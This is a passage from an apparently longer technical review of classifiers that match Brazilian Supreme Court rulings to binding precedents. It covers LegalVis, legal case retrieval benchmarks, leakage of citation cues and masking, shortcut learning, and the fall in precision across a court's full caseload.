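Resck and colleagues had already built this kind of classifier into a tool for lawyers. LegalVis, which they described in 2022, displays STF rulings on a timeline and marks those that cite a binding precedent or perhaps should have. Their sample of 6,730 rulings was split about evenly among the ten precedents. LegalVis compresses the TF-IDF values of each ruling into 50 numbers, and a single linear SVM uses these to match the ruling to one of the ten. They held back a tenth of the sample for the final test, and the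 SVM matched 96% of those rulings to the correct precedent.

Longformer had been almost as accurate in preliminary tests (93%, against 94% for the SVM). But it gave nearly every ruling a probability close to 0 or 1, which made the probabilities useless as a measure of confidence, and LegalVis needed such a measure because its users set the threshold themselves. For the 30,000 rulings with no recorded citation, the choice of threshold made a great difference:

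| Threshold | Suggested matches, all ten precedents | Suggested matches, precedent 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 148 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1,180 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 2,839 | 85 |

One of these probabilities can also be high when no precedent applies, because the classifier has no "none of these" category and LegalVis rescales the ten probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a ruling on fishing licences, to which none of the precedents applies, gets an initial probability of 0.02 for precedent 4 and 0.0001 for each of the other nine. These values are correctly low, but rescaling raises the probability for precedent 4 to 0.02 ÷ 0.0209, or about 0.96, so the ruling appears as a match even at the 0.95 threshold.

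Six legal experts who had not worked on LegalVis tried it out: two attorneys, two researchers, a legal assistant and a trainee. After watching a video about the system, they used it to answer questions about a justice's rulings. They were also asked to find a ruling that LegalVis had matched to a precedent the ruling did not cite, and to point out the relevant passage. One expert chose a ruling that did cite the precedent, so that answer was discarded. Four of the other five picked passages in line with those LegalVis had identified as important. All six called the tool useful and five thought it would save them time, though one found a few of its suggestions only loosely related to the precedent.

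The trial shows that lawyers could use LegalVis and liked it, but it provides little evidence of how often the suggestions were right. Each expert had to examine only one suggested match, and LegalVis had already highlighted the important passages, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers also did not time the experts with and without the tool.

### Explaining a match by removing text

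The highlighting in LegalVis comes from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works with any classifier that produces a score. LIME makes many copies of a ruling, deletes random parts of each copy and has the classifier score them all. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the score from the parts that remain. If copies of the handcuffs ruling score about 0.4 higher when they include the sentence "the defendant remained in handcuffs throughout the hearing", that sentence gets an importance of about 0.4, while a sentence that doesn't affect the score gets zero.

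LegalVis deletes whole sentences, which are easier for lawyers to interpret than single words. Tinarrage and colleagues deleted words instead, to find out what Longformer relied on. In 19% of the rulings on precedent 26, the five most important words included "SP", the abbreviation for the state of São Paulo. Much of the litigation over that precedent came from São Paulo, so the abbreviation helps predict a citation, but a prisoner's home state doesn't affect whether the precedent applies. LIME is valuable for exposing such shortcuts.

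Measuring each word's importance to a match does not show whether the match is legally correct. LegalVis gave one corruption investigation a score of 0.95 for precedent 14, on access to evidence, but Resck and colleagues could not find a reason that justified the match. The regression used to measure importance also only approximates the classifier. If a classifier responds to "use" and "handcuffs" only when they occur together, giving each word a separate importance is misleading.

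A language model can turn such findings into readable prose. Bertho had a Gemma model write explanations in legal Portuguese around the phrases that an SVM had treated as important. The explanations mentioned about 77% of the phrases, and the figure was almost the same when a different model had classified the document but the phrases still came from the SVM. An explanation can therefore score well on this measure while giving one model's reasons for another model's decision.

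### Ranking cases when there is no fixed list

In similar-case retrieval, any of thousands of cases could be relevant, and most have no training examples. Retrieval systems therefore score every case in the collection against the current case and return a ranked list.

The standard keyword method, *BM25*, is a refinement of TF-IDF. For each word in the query, which here may be an entire case, it multiplies the word's rarity by

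(2.2 × *f*) ÷ (*f* + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × *L*))

and adds up the results. Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the candidate case, and *L* is the candidate's length divided by the average length. (The constants are common settings, which developers can adjust.) In a case of average length, one occurrence of "handcuffs" counts as 1, ten occurrences count as 1.96, and no number of repetitions can exceed 2.2. In a case twice as long, a single occurrence counts as only 0.71. These adjustments prevent long or repetitive rulings from dominating the list.

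*Embedding search* compares meanings instead of words. The system computes an embedding for every case in advance and another for the query, then ranks the cases by cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. In *Case Retrieval for Legal Judgment Prediction in Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhang and Dou used this method to find past Chinese criminal cases and fed them into a program that predicts judgments. In one of their tests, the program predicted the relevant law and the charge slightly more accurately than the best earlier system, but the sentence less accurately (38% against 41%). Cases with similar embeddings may differ in the respects that determine a sentence.

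*Re-ranking* is slower but more thorough. A second model processes the query and one candidate case together, so it can compare individual passages. It must repeat this for every pair, so systems generally re-rank only a shortlist of perhaps 200 cases. The second model can be a language model that outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the candidate is relevant, with the probability of "yes" as the score.

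Other systems build a graph that links similar cases, such as those that share vocabulary or criminal charges. This can improve the ranking, but it can be slow. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cassette* that their earlier graph system needed nearly an hour for one query on a collection of 55,192 Chinese cases. Their new version does most of the graph calculations in advance.

### How well current retrieval systems do

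Developers need to know which cases a search should have returned, and the easiest evidence to collect is again what judges cited. COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing, uses decisions of the Federal Court of Canada. The organisers remove the citations from a decision, and the competing systems try to find the cited cases in a large collection. As with the Brazilian labels, a relevant case that the judge did not cite counts as a wrong answer.

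Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* that their system, the winner that year, had an F1 score of 0.422. Its precision and recall were both about 42%, so it found roughly four in ten of the cited cases, and six in ten of its suggestions were wrong. The best score in 2025 was 0.335, but the test cases change each year, so better systems may not account for the whole improvement.

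Ngo and colleagues first discarded candidates dated later than the query, which the judge could not have cited. They then split the long decisions into chunks and used embedding search to shortlist 200 candidates. The shortlist included about 84% of the cited cases, so the re-ranking step could not recover the other 16%. For re-ranking, a small neural network that combined word overlap, embedding similarity and details such as the area of law scored higher than fine-tuned language models (0.422 against 0.388). Another model estimated how many cases to return for each query, since a decision may cite one case or several. None of the named models in the winning system had more than about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a stronger language model might pick out the cited cases from the same shortlist more accurately.

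A classifier can score much higher in its developers' own tests than on new cases. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1*, measured an F1 score of 0.311 by repeatedly training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest. In the competition, their system scored 0.177 and came 35th out of 54 entries. They first blamed an incomplete shortlist, differences between older and newer cases, and a badly chosen threshold, but they could not reproduce the drop when they tested each of these explanations. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes another entry that used the same type of model for its final ranking, also with 34 input features, and scored 0.314.

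The Chinese benchmark LeCaRD relies on people to grade the relevance of cases, which avoids the problem of missing citations. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Learn*, searched the 55,192 documents of its second version with BM25 and three embedding models. The table shows the percentage of relevant cases that each method placed near the top of its list:

| Method | In the top 50 | In the top 100 | In the top 1,000 |
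|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38 | 49 | 77 |
| BGE-M3 (general embeddings) | 28 | 37 | 74 |
| SAILER (legal embeddings) | 19 | 28 | 79 |
| ReaKase (legal embeddings) | 31 | 42 | 84 |

BM25 did best in the part of the list that a judge might read, but its top 100 results included only 49% of the relevant cases. Tao and colleagues then had a language model add synonyms and legal terms to the queries, which raised that share to 51%.

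Published scores for LeCaRD often look far better than this because many measure an easier task, in which the system only has to rank a small pool of candidates for each query. The usual measure, NDCG@10, is 1 when the first ten are in the ideal order, and the best systems reach 0.85 to 0.88. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*, tested a simple rule that puts all candidates with the same main criminal charge as the query first and uses BM25 to order the cases within each group. This rule closed 99.2% of the gap between BM25 and the best trained system.

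The benchmark's definition of relevance partly explains this result, because its top grades require the key elements of the crime to match. The rule also depends on knowing the correct charge. When a program predicted the charges, the rule closed 77% of the gap. The rule was less successful on LeCaRD's first version, and a trained model beat it on a third benchmark, which had only 40 queries.

Liu and colleagues also compared the systems on candidate cases with the same charge as the query. The best system's lead over BM25, a keyword search method, shrank from 0.103 to 0.026. A judge in a theft case already knows to look at other theft cases, so the smaller figure better indicates how much the trained system would add.

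## When the text gives away the answer

Researchers train and test precedent classifiers on finished rulings, because courts publish those. A clerk would run the same classifier on an undecided appeal. Suppose a public servant sues for a raise that colleagues in another department have received. The STF's ruling might state that Súmula Vinculante 37 bars the claim, and a program could then find the right precedent by reading the number. The original appeal would not cite it, since the servant's lawyer has little reason to name the rule that defeats the claim.

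*Leakage* occurs when a model's input contains information that reveals the answer and would be missing in real use. In precedent matching, this information is usually a *citation cue*, wording that identifies the cited precedent, such as its number or a quotation from it. Whether a passage counts as leakage depends on what the tool is for. LegalVis looks for finished rulings that should have cited a precedent, so its input can include the justice's reasoning but not the citation. For a tool that sorts new appeals, everything the justice wrote is leakage.

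The summary of the facts can also give away the answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) warn that judges may select and present the facts of a case in light of the result. A justice who intends to apply precedent 37 will probably describe a public servant's claim as a demand for equal treatment, even if the servant's lawyer described it as the correction of a payroll error.

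### Deleting the citations

The usual remedy is *masking*, which means deleting or blanking citation cues before training or testing. Tinarrage and colleagues used search patterns to find every mention of a binding precedent. For the TF-IDF and LSTM classifiers, they deleted the mentions. They also removed dates because they wanted to find rulings issued before the precedents existed. A classifier that associated precedent 37 with recent years would miss a similar ruling from 2005. For Longformer, they replaced each mention with mask tokens, placeholders that stand for hidden text, and kept the original length.

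The labels came from a search for the citations, so the same search on unmasked text would score 100%. With the citations masked, the SVM's F1 score was still at least 96.9% for every precedent, so masking lowered it by about three points at most. Either the vocabulary of each subject is enough to identify the precedent, or other cues survived the masking, but the scores alone don't show which.

### What the deletions left behind

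A search pattern that finds the name "Súmula Vinculante 37" does not find the text of that precedent. The wording of precedent 37 came from súmula 339, so it already appeared in older rulings. Resck and colleagues found a match to precedent 37 in a February 2013 appeal that quotes súmula 339 and so contains nearly all of the precedent's text. The match is legally sound, but a program that compared strings of words would also have found it.

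Resck and colleagues treat that appeal as an exception among the older documents, which usually share a precedent's reasoning without its wording. But justices can quote a precedent in rulings issued after it, and those rulings supply the training labels. One task in the LegalVis trial was to find a decision that both cited a precedent and contained its text, and all six legal experts completed it.

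Neither team describes deleting such quotations. This could matter a good deal because the TF-IDF classifiers relied mostly on words from the precedents themselves. A ruling that quotes precedent 11 contains the heavily weighted words "use", "handcuffs" and "nullity", however the justice then decides the case.

Masking can also miss an unusual form of citation, such as "verbete vinculante" ("binding entry"). If the masking pattern had the same gap as Resck and colleagues' labelling pattern, a ruling that cited precedent 10 by both its usual name and this one would get the label 10 from the usual name and keep the other citation, including the number, in its text. Resck and colleagues count the match they found in the September 2013 complaint as a success, although its text contained this kind of citation. They have some grounds for this, because LIME marked a paragraph about the full-bench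 rule as important, and the citation was in a different paragraph. But the classifier could still use the citation, so the example is weaker evidence than a ruling with no citation would be.

Stock passages are harder to classify. "Cálculos" ("calculations") is one of the most important words for precedent 17, although the precedent does not contain it. Tinarrage and colleagues explain that the word comes up in disputes about interest and also in a related STF thesis, which 79 of the labelled rulings reproduce. A classifier that relies on this word may have learned something about interest on public debts, or it may be recognising a paragraph that justices paste into their rulings.

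### Fair evidence and shortcuts

LIME also showed that Longformer relied on some words with no obvious link to a precedent's subject. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no legal bearing on whether the precedent applies. One sign that a word is a shortcut is that a lawyer would give the same answer if only that word changed.

"2015" was among the five most important words in 9% of the rulings on precedent 37. Tinarrage and colleagues link it to a surge of litigation that year and see it as a sign that the model picked up the precedent's context. The link to a real event is useful to a historian, but the year doesn't determine whether a pay claim falls under precedent 37, and it doesn't help classify a ruling from 2005 or an appeal filed today. It is also odd that the year was still in the texts. Perhaps the step that removed dates was not applied to Longformer's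 texts, or perhaps the pattern used to remove them missed years that stood alone or formed part of a case number. The published description is consistent with either explanation.

"SP", the abbreviation for São Paulo that influenced matches to precedent 26, is a shortcut of the same kind. "Geral" ("general") is less clear. It was important in 11% of the rulings on that precedent, and it comes from the title of the Prosecutor General or the name of that office, which appears in 59% of the rulings that cite precedent 26. Prosecutors may ask for the psychological examination that the precedent permits, so their involvement is somewhat related to the legal question, but they can also appear in a case where nobody disputes the examination.

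"Reclamação", the name of the complaint procedure, was important in about 2% of the rulings on precedent 11. The procedure is a real feature of these cases, and a clerk would know it on the day the case arrived. But a litigant can only complain that a court disregarded precedent 11 once it exists. The case that prompted the precedent reached the STF as a petition for habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention. A classifier that favours complaints will therefore tend to miss the older rulings that Tinarrage and colleagues were looking for.

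The same cue can thus be acceptable in one use and harmful in another:

| Cue | Finding missing citations in finished rulings | Finding rulings older than the precedent | Sorting new appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handcuffs" | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Quoted text of the precedent | Fair, though a text search would do | Rare, except through an older rule such as súmula 339 | Usually missing |
| "Reclamação" | Weak evidence | Misleading | Known, but reveals only the type of case |
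| "SP" | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| "2015" | Shortcut | Missing | Missing or irrelevant |

Some of these words probably come from the document's header, which lists the type of case and where it came from. Tinarrage and colleagues gave the classifiers whole documents. Removing the header would be a simple way to find out how much it contributed.

Masking a citation can also give away the answer. If a developer trains a classifier on rulings that cite precedent 37 and rulings that cite nothing, and masks the citations, every positive example contains a mask and no negative example does. A program that checks only for masks would then get a perfect score. Tinarrage and colleagues avoided this problem because every ruling in their labelled collection cites at least one of ten precedents, so each should contain a mask or a deletion.

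Masking may still leave fainter clues to the precedent. A justice who applies a precedent may name it ten times, while one who mentions it in passing names it once, and the number of masks preserves that difference. Masks of the original length may also help to distinguish precedents 3 and 4 from the other eight, which have two-digit numbers. A deletion leaves no detectable gap for TF-IDF, which ignores word order. Tinarrage and colleagues do not report testing these effects. They prepared the texts differently for each type of model, so some of the small differences between the models' scores could be due to the preparation.

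### How far the cues alone can go

Three studies of other legal tasks suggest how much a program can achieve with leaked information. Watson and colleagues examined 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The programs had to predict whether each claim succeeded, failed or ended in some other way, such as an order for more evidence. They received only a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts, rather than the judgment itself. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the result.

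The instructions did not fully work. Two legal experts read the 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them found revealing language in 289, or 26%. All but one of the trained classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a classifier that counted single words, probably because a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed" reveals the result only when the words appear together.

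The best classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had a language model pick out those that seemed to disclose the result, such as "claimant failed to", and trained another classifier on only the 200 it chose. This classifier's macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, was 56 out of 100, compared with 62 for the full set. Legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 51. Always predicting that the claim failed would score about 22, given how often each outcome occurs in the whole collection.

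A program may not need training to classify documents that state their own category. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) builds classification tasks from the categories that courts in five European countries record in their public registries. In one task, the program must decide whether a Dutch document is a court's judgment (*uitspraak*) or an advisory opinion to the Supreme Court (*conclusie*). There were 499 of each, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. Ovcharov searched the first 1,500 characters of each document for the category names, without a model. This method was right 96% of the time, because the documents usually print their category near the top.

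The same scan identified the type of French court in 84% of documents, while always giving the same answer would have been right in 33%. The website from which Ovcharov collected the 1,000 Lithuanian decisions had added a header to each one stating the type of case and its subject. Removing the header lowered the scan's accuracy on the type of case from 75% to 49%. A builder who had not looked at the raw text would have credited the models with the extra accuracy.

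Predicting which statutes apply to a case is more like matching it to a precedent. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) uses two common datasets for this task. ILSI has about 66,000 descriptions of Indian cases, each labelled with one or more of 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code. ECtHR_B has 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the possible labels are ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

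Pawar and colleagues print examples from this material in which the input still names statutes. An Indian case about a bank's forged minutes cites section 93 of a Maharashtra law on co-operative societies. A case about conditions in a Russian detention centre cites the article of Russia's administrative code under which a court had ordered the applicant's removal. Neither citation is an answer, because the labels come only from the Penal Code and the Convention. But they show that references to legislation were not all removed, and a description that said "charged under section 465" would contain its label. The Indian description also ends by reporting that the appellants' arguments failed, which no one could have known when the case began.

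These examples do not show how often a description contains its own label. Pawar and colleagues chose to print some of the sentences that one of their models treated as most important, and those examples are more reassuring. For the section on theft from a building, one is about machinery that had disappeared from a room, which is the kind of fact a lawyer would look for.

### What happens when the cues go

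Removing leaked information had very different effects in the two studies that measured it. When Watson and colleagues deleted the 200 suspicious phrases from the test claims, their best classifier's score fell from 62.3 to 60.9. When they deleted the phrases before training as well, the new classifier scored 61.6. They conclude that models rely on shortcuts when available but can use other evidence if the shortcuts are removed.

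The 200 phrases alone can produce 90% of the full score, yet removing them lowers it only slightly, probably because the text contains many overlapping clues and the classifier can use others instead. Some of those other clues may be leaks too, since the language model's list of revealing phrases was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, its choices matched a law professor's only 53% of the time, and the professor's matched a second reviewer's only 73% of the time. The small drop therefore shows only that the classifier could do without those 200 phrases, and it might still rely on other leaks.

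Ovcharov's results were more dramatic. He replaced the names of the categories with a mask and gave the same documents to nine language models again. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after masking for the scan and two of the models:

| Task | Scan | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document type | 96.5 → 51.2 | 99.8 → 52.3 | 100.0 → 99.9 |
| French document type | 45.0 → 16.9 | 66.7 → 36.6 | 75.2 → 74.5 |
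| Czech document type | 56.3 → 45.8 | 69.8 → 54.4 | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| Lithuanian case type | 48.8 → 25.1 | 72.9 → 59.5 | 94.8 → 95.7 |
| French court type | 83.9 → 33.2 | 99.1 → 92.4 | 99.9 → 99.9 |

Masking the Dutch documents took Qwen3 32B from a near-perfect score to little better than a coin toss, but hardly changed Sonnet 5's score. The largest gap between any two of the nine models grew from 0.6 percentage points to 47.6. A court that compared only the unmasked scores would have thought that any of these models would do.

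Even Sonnet 5's masked score does not prove that it can distinguish a judgment from an opinion by content, because every Dutch opinion in the task came from the office of the Procurator General, and the masked documents still named that office. A model could answer correctly by noticing who wrote the document. Ovcharov therefore treats a masked score as an upper limit on what a model can do beyond looking up the name.

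Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. On a Polish task, the models scored only slightly above the scan's 66% on unmasked text, and Ovcharov at first concluded that they were just looking up the category. After masking, the scan fell to 33% but the models still scored between 57% and 71%, so they were using other evidence as well.

### Tests for leakage

The easiest test is a text search, which needs no model. For the STF rulings, a developer could search the masked texts for "súmula 339", for "verbete vinculante" and for any run of eight or more words from a precedent. If this finds the right precedent in, say, 40% of the test rulings, the developer should report the classifier's score on the other 60% separately. Tinarrage and colleagues used a keyword search as a related baseline, but they searched for words about each precedent's subject, so their results don't measure how often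 rulings quote the precedent.

The next step is to report scores with and without masking. Ovcharov recommends doing this for several models, because one may need a cue that another can ignore. For precedents, comparing levels of masking would be more useful. A developer could first delete only the numbers, then the quotations as well, and finally the headers and stock passages. A large drop in the score at one step would show which kind of text the classifier had relied on.

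Masking cannot undo the way a judge has framed the facts, so the most direct test uses documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Medvedeva and others, who trained models on documents from the European Court of Human Rights that predated its judgments. Those models did worse than models trained on summaries taken from the judgments. Part of the drop may be due to missing facts, because the early documents can lack information that the court learned later and legitimately relied on. But a clerk also lacks that information when an appeal arrives. Researchers can rarely get such documents in large numbers, but a court already has them in its own case files.

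Where only rulings are available, a developer can at least cut them off before the reasoning. STF documents normally have a section, the *relatório*, that sets out the case history and the parties' arguments. The justice still writes it, but it comes before the explanation of how precedents apply. Ovcharov similarly gave models only the facts from French decisions and asked for the outcome. The scan then did no better than always giving the most common answer (32%), and the best model reached 44%. Most of these decisions came from France's highest ordinary court, which reviews points of law, so the facts alone may not have been enough to predict the outcome.

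Finally, developers can train on older rulings and test on newer ones. Tinarrage and colleagues split their rulings at random, although they note that some STF decisions are copies of others. Suppose a justice issues 100 nearly identical rulings in one dispute. If a random tenth of the data is held back for testing, about 90 of those rulings will go into training and ten into the test. A classifier that gets those ten right, along with five of ten rulings on new disputes, scores 75% overall but only 50% on the new disputes.

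Resck and colleagues removed documents with identical text, which helps, but this would miss a copy with a different name and one changed paragraph. Watson and colleagues kept all the claims from one judgment on the same side of the split. Splitting by date also exposes a classifier's reliance on cues such as "2015", but it leaves little training data for recent precedents. If the training data stopped at the end of 2015, precedent 37 would have only 14 months of citations.

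Large language models complicate this test because their training data may already include the rulings or commentary on them. Ovcharov compared the nine models' accuracy on decisions up to 2023 with their accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine were less accurate on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Two models whose training data ended before 2025 lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, no more than several of the others, so there was no sign that memorization explained the results. The safest rulings for testing a precedent classifier are those issued after the model's training data ends.

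### What masking costs

Masking can remove legally relevant text. Precedent 26, for example, settled whether a 2007 law on prison regimes applied to earlier crimes. A lawyer would want to know when the prisoner committed the offence, but a program that deletes every date would remove that information. Deleting quotations poses a similar problem, because a justice who distinguishes a case may quote the precedent and then explain why the facts fall outside it. The explanation may make little sense without the quotation.

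In the employment study, one of the suspicious phrases was "unauthorised deduction from". It strongly predicted success, but lawyers also use it to name a common type of claim, an unauthorised deduction from wages, so deleting it hides what the worker was complaining about. The phrase "respondents failed to" could introduce either the tribunal's finding or the worker's allegation, and a list of three-word phrases cannot distinguish them.

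Masking can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the law. On the Lithuanian task, it raised the number of times Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in several lines instead of one word from 89 to 226. The scoring program read only the first line, so part of the model's 18.7-point drop came from the format of its answers.

Narrower masks would do less damage. For precedent 26, a developer could replace the date of each offence with "before the 2007 law" or "after the 2007 law", which hides the year but keeps the legal point. Someone who knows the subject would have to write such a rule for each precedent and revise it whenever the law changed.

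## From a good test score to a whole court's caseload

A classifier can pass every test for leakage and still do badly on a court's whole caseload, because its test set contains only rulings like those in the training data. Tinarrage and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the 29,743 STF rulings known to cite at least one of ten binding precedents, then ran them on the full collection of 634,068 rulings. Of the 25 classifiers (five methods for each of five precedents), 24 had F1 scores above 90% on the test set. On the full collection, at the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifiers produced far too many matches.

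### Rulings unlike any in the training data

Every ruling in the training data, including the negative examples, cited one of the ten precedents, so the classifier had no examples of how the same words appear in other rulings. Among the training rulings, the word "use" helps to tell a case about the use of handcuffs from a dispute about salaries or pensions. It is a poor clue among the 604,325 rulings that cite none of the ten precedents, where a criminal appeal may concern the use of a gun or a forged passport.

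Tinarrage and colleagues warned that the wording and the proportion of true matches would differ in the full collection, and that nobody could measure the resulting errors directly because the other rulings have no labels.

### Why precision falls when true matches are rare

The proportion of true matches matters even if the wording stays the same. In the test for precedent 11, on handcuffs, the SVM made one false match among the 2,891 rulings that did not cite the precedent. Suppose that the SVM makes errors at the same rates on the full collection, and that the 830 rulings citing precedent 11 are the only true matches there:

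| | Labelled test | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 2,974 | 634,068 |
| True matches | 83 (2.8%) | 830 (0.13%) |
| Right matches reported | 81 | 810 |
| False matches reported | 1 | 219 |
| Precision | 99% | 79% |

Precision drops by 20 points even though the SVM is no worse at classifying any single ruling. The drop occurs because the full collection has ten times as many true matches but 219 times as many rulings that the SVM could wrongly label as matches.

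Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, give the general formula:

precision = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of true matches in the collection, *r* is recall, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of non-matches that the classifier wrongly reports as matches. The formula was tested on a program that detects economic announcements from sudden moves in share-index prices. When the program ran only on dates with a real announcement, all its detections were right. When about one candidate date in ten had an announcement, 18% were right. The formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the precision from two easier sets of dates would have given about 95%. Although this example is not about law, the formula holds for any yes-or-no classifier.

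The false positive rate is hard to estimate. The figure of 219 false matches in the full collection is based on a single one in the test, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 1,200. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 99% to 40%. For precedent 26, on prison regimes, the SVM made no false matches on some 2,880 test rulings, but that result is still compatible with about 660 in the full collection, which would lower precision to 59%.

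*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, describes the same problem in terms of how many times more likely a classifier is to flag a true case than a false one. The full collection has 763 rulings that don't cite precedent 11 for every one that does, so this ratio must reach 763 for half the matches to be right, and about 6,900 for 90% precision. The SVM's test results imply a ratio of about 2,800, which makes it very selective by most standards. The study's estimate for COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk, is 4.3.

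Rarity explains only part of the LSTM's excess matches for precedent 11. Scaling up its test results, which included nine false matches, gives about 2,700 matches in the full collection. The LSTM reported about 15,900, apparently even after the researchers had raised its threshold to 0.998. Most of the excess must come from the unfamiliar wording.

The researchers also discarded matches outside the relevant branch of law. Only 153,165 of the rulings are in criminal law or criminal procedure, so if the false matches for precedent 11 were spread evenly across all the rulings, this step would have removed about three-quarters of them. But it changed the yearly counts only slightly, probably because the false matches were concentrated in criminal cases, whose wording is closest to that of the handcuff rulings.

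### Raising the threshold

Tinarrage and colleagues had no labels for choosing new thresholds, so they used citations instead. For each classifier, they chose the highest threshold at which it still found a fixed share of the rulings that cite the precedent. They set this share at 90% for precedents 11, 17 and 37, and 70% for precedents 14 and 26, and acknowledge that these values are arbitrary. Of the 25 new thresholds, 19 were above 0.95. The exceptions were the five random forests and Longformer's classifier for precedent 11. Longformer's threshold for precedent 26 rounded to 1.000, so a difference in the fourth decimal place could determine whether a ruling counted as a match.

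The published percentages imply these totals for precedent 11 (logistic regression is a linear method similar to the SVM):

| Classifier | Matches in the full collection | Share that mention handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with random forest | 701 | 94% |
| TF-IDF with SVM | 743 | 88% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 819 | 83% |
| Longformer | 893 | 91% |
| LSTM | about 15,900 | 4% |

For four of the five classifiers, the repair brought the number of matches close to the 830 rulings that cite the precedent, but the LSTM's total shows a gap in the method. The rule guarantees that a classifier finds most of the known citations, but it does not limit how many other rulings the classifier reports.

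The recall figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers had used about nine-tenths of the citing rulings to train and adjust the classifiers. Classifiers tend to give higher scores to texts they were trained on. A threshold that kept 92% of those rulings and only 72% of the held-out ones would still reach 90% recall overall. Setting the threshold on the held-out rulings alone would be fairer, but there are only 83 of them for precedent 11.

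The method also penalises a classifier for finding later rulings that apply the precedent without citing it, because only recorded citations count as true matches. The researchers judged each classifier partly by how closely its yearly matches followed the yearly citations. This favours classifiers that find little more than a text search would. The random forests followed the citations most closely for all five precedents, but for two of those precedents they were nearly useless on older rulings.

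The lower target of 70% has a drawback too, because it allows a classifier to miss up to 480 of the 1,601 rulings that name precedent 14 and 286 of the 954 that name precedent 26. These counts exclude rulings that apply either precedent without naming it.

### False matches that come in batches

Tinarrage and colleagues investigated the classifiers' matches by plotting them by year, comparing their vocabulary and reading some of them. The LSTM's problem with precedent 11 was the word "uso" ("use"), which appeared in 9,586 (60%) of its matches. In rulings that cite the precedent, "uso" usually appears with "algemas" ("handcuffs"). The researchers measured how often such pairs occurred together in the citing rulings and in each classifier's matches. Only the LSTM's matches lacked the link between these two words. This check is useful because it needs no labels, although a false match can contain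 the right pair of words.

Tinarrage and colleagues think a copied passage caused some of the false matches for precedent 14, which concerns access to evidence. On 4 April 2017, Justice Edson Fachin decided 255 requests connected with Operation Lava Jato ("Car Wash"), a large corruption investigation, and allowed inquiries into politicians to proceed. In all 255 decisions, he used very similar language to explain why making the material public would not harm the defence. That passage touches on the subject of precedent 14, but the decisions as a whole have little to do with it. Four of the five classifiers showed a peak in matches at this time.

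The vocabulary of the matches again suggested a problem. Between 86% and 96% of these four classifiers' matches contained "autos" ("case records"), but far fewer, only 42% for Longformer, also contained "acesso" ("access"), the word that makes a dispute about records relevant to the precedent. The random forest, which had learned to use both words, did not produce the peak.

Such copying makes the earlier arithmetic unreliable, because that arithmetic assumes errors occur independently. If the classifier misreads one copied paragraph, it can add dozens of false matches in a day. A court that tested its classifier in March 2017 would have seen no sign of this.

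Agreement between the classifiers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers, because the classifiers learned from the same labels. The researchers had hoped to use it as a check, reasoning that a peak was more likely to be real if several classifiers showed it. For precedent 14, however, four classifiers agreed on a peak made up largely of irrelevant rulings. Four also agreed on a peak in 2002–2005 for precedent 17, which concerns interest on court-ordered debts. Most of the rulings in that peak mention such debts but not late payment, so they concern a related subject.

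The Lava Jato passage may also explain why LegalVis matched a corruption investigation, Inq 4413, to precedent 14, a match for which Resck and colleagues could find no reason. The document is a September 2017 decision in which Justice Fachin followed an earlier ruling connected with Lava Jato. He may have reused the April passage there, but this is only a guess.

Keyword searches can also produce many errors at once. For example, citations of one case, ARE 965.920, inflated the results for "handcuffs" after 2016. The trained classifiers, except for the LSTM, did not show this jump, so they improved on the keyword search here.

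### Missed rulings, and a discovery

The random forest that avoided the Lava Jato peak missed a wave of rulings on precedent 26 that the other four classifiers showed. A keyword search found 659 rulings from 2006 to 2008, after the STF had struck down the ban on moving people convicted of heinous crimes to a more open prison regime. The researchers inspected these rulings and judged that they concerned the precedent's subject.

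Two words explain much of the failure. "Realização" ("carrying out") appeared in 87% of the random forest's 529 matches from 2012 to 2019, and "subjetivos" ("subjective") in 78%. Each appeared in only about 60% of the 659 older rulings. Tinarrage and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned unnecessary restrictions. Both words occur in precedent 26, which refers to "subjective requirements" and to carrying out an examination. The random forest may therefore have learned partly to recognise quotations from the precedent, which did not exist in 2006.

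Precedent 37, on public servants' pay, has the same wording as the earlier súmula 339, which provides a rare way to check whether the classifiers missed older rulings. Before 2012, they matched far fewer rulings than actually cited the súmula. The word "isonomia" ("equal treatment") appears in 65% of the rulings that cite the súmula, but in 76% to 90% of the matches from the three word-count classifiers. These three had come to depend on that word, so they could easily miss rulings that described the same claim in other terms.

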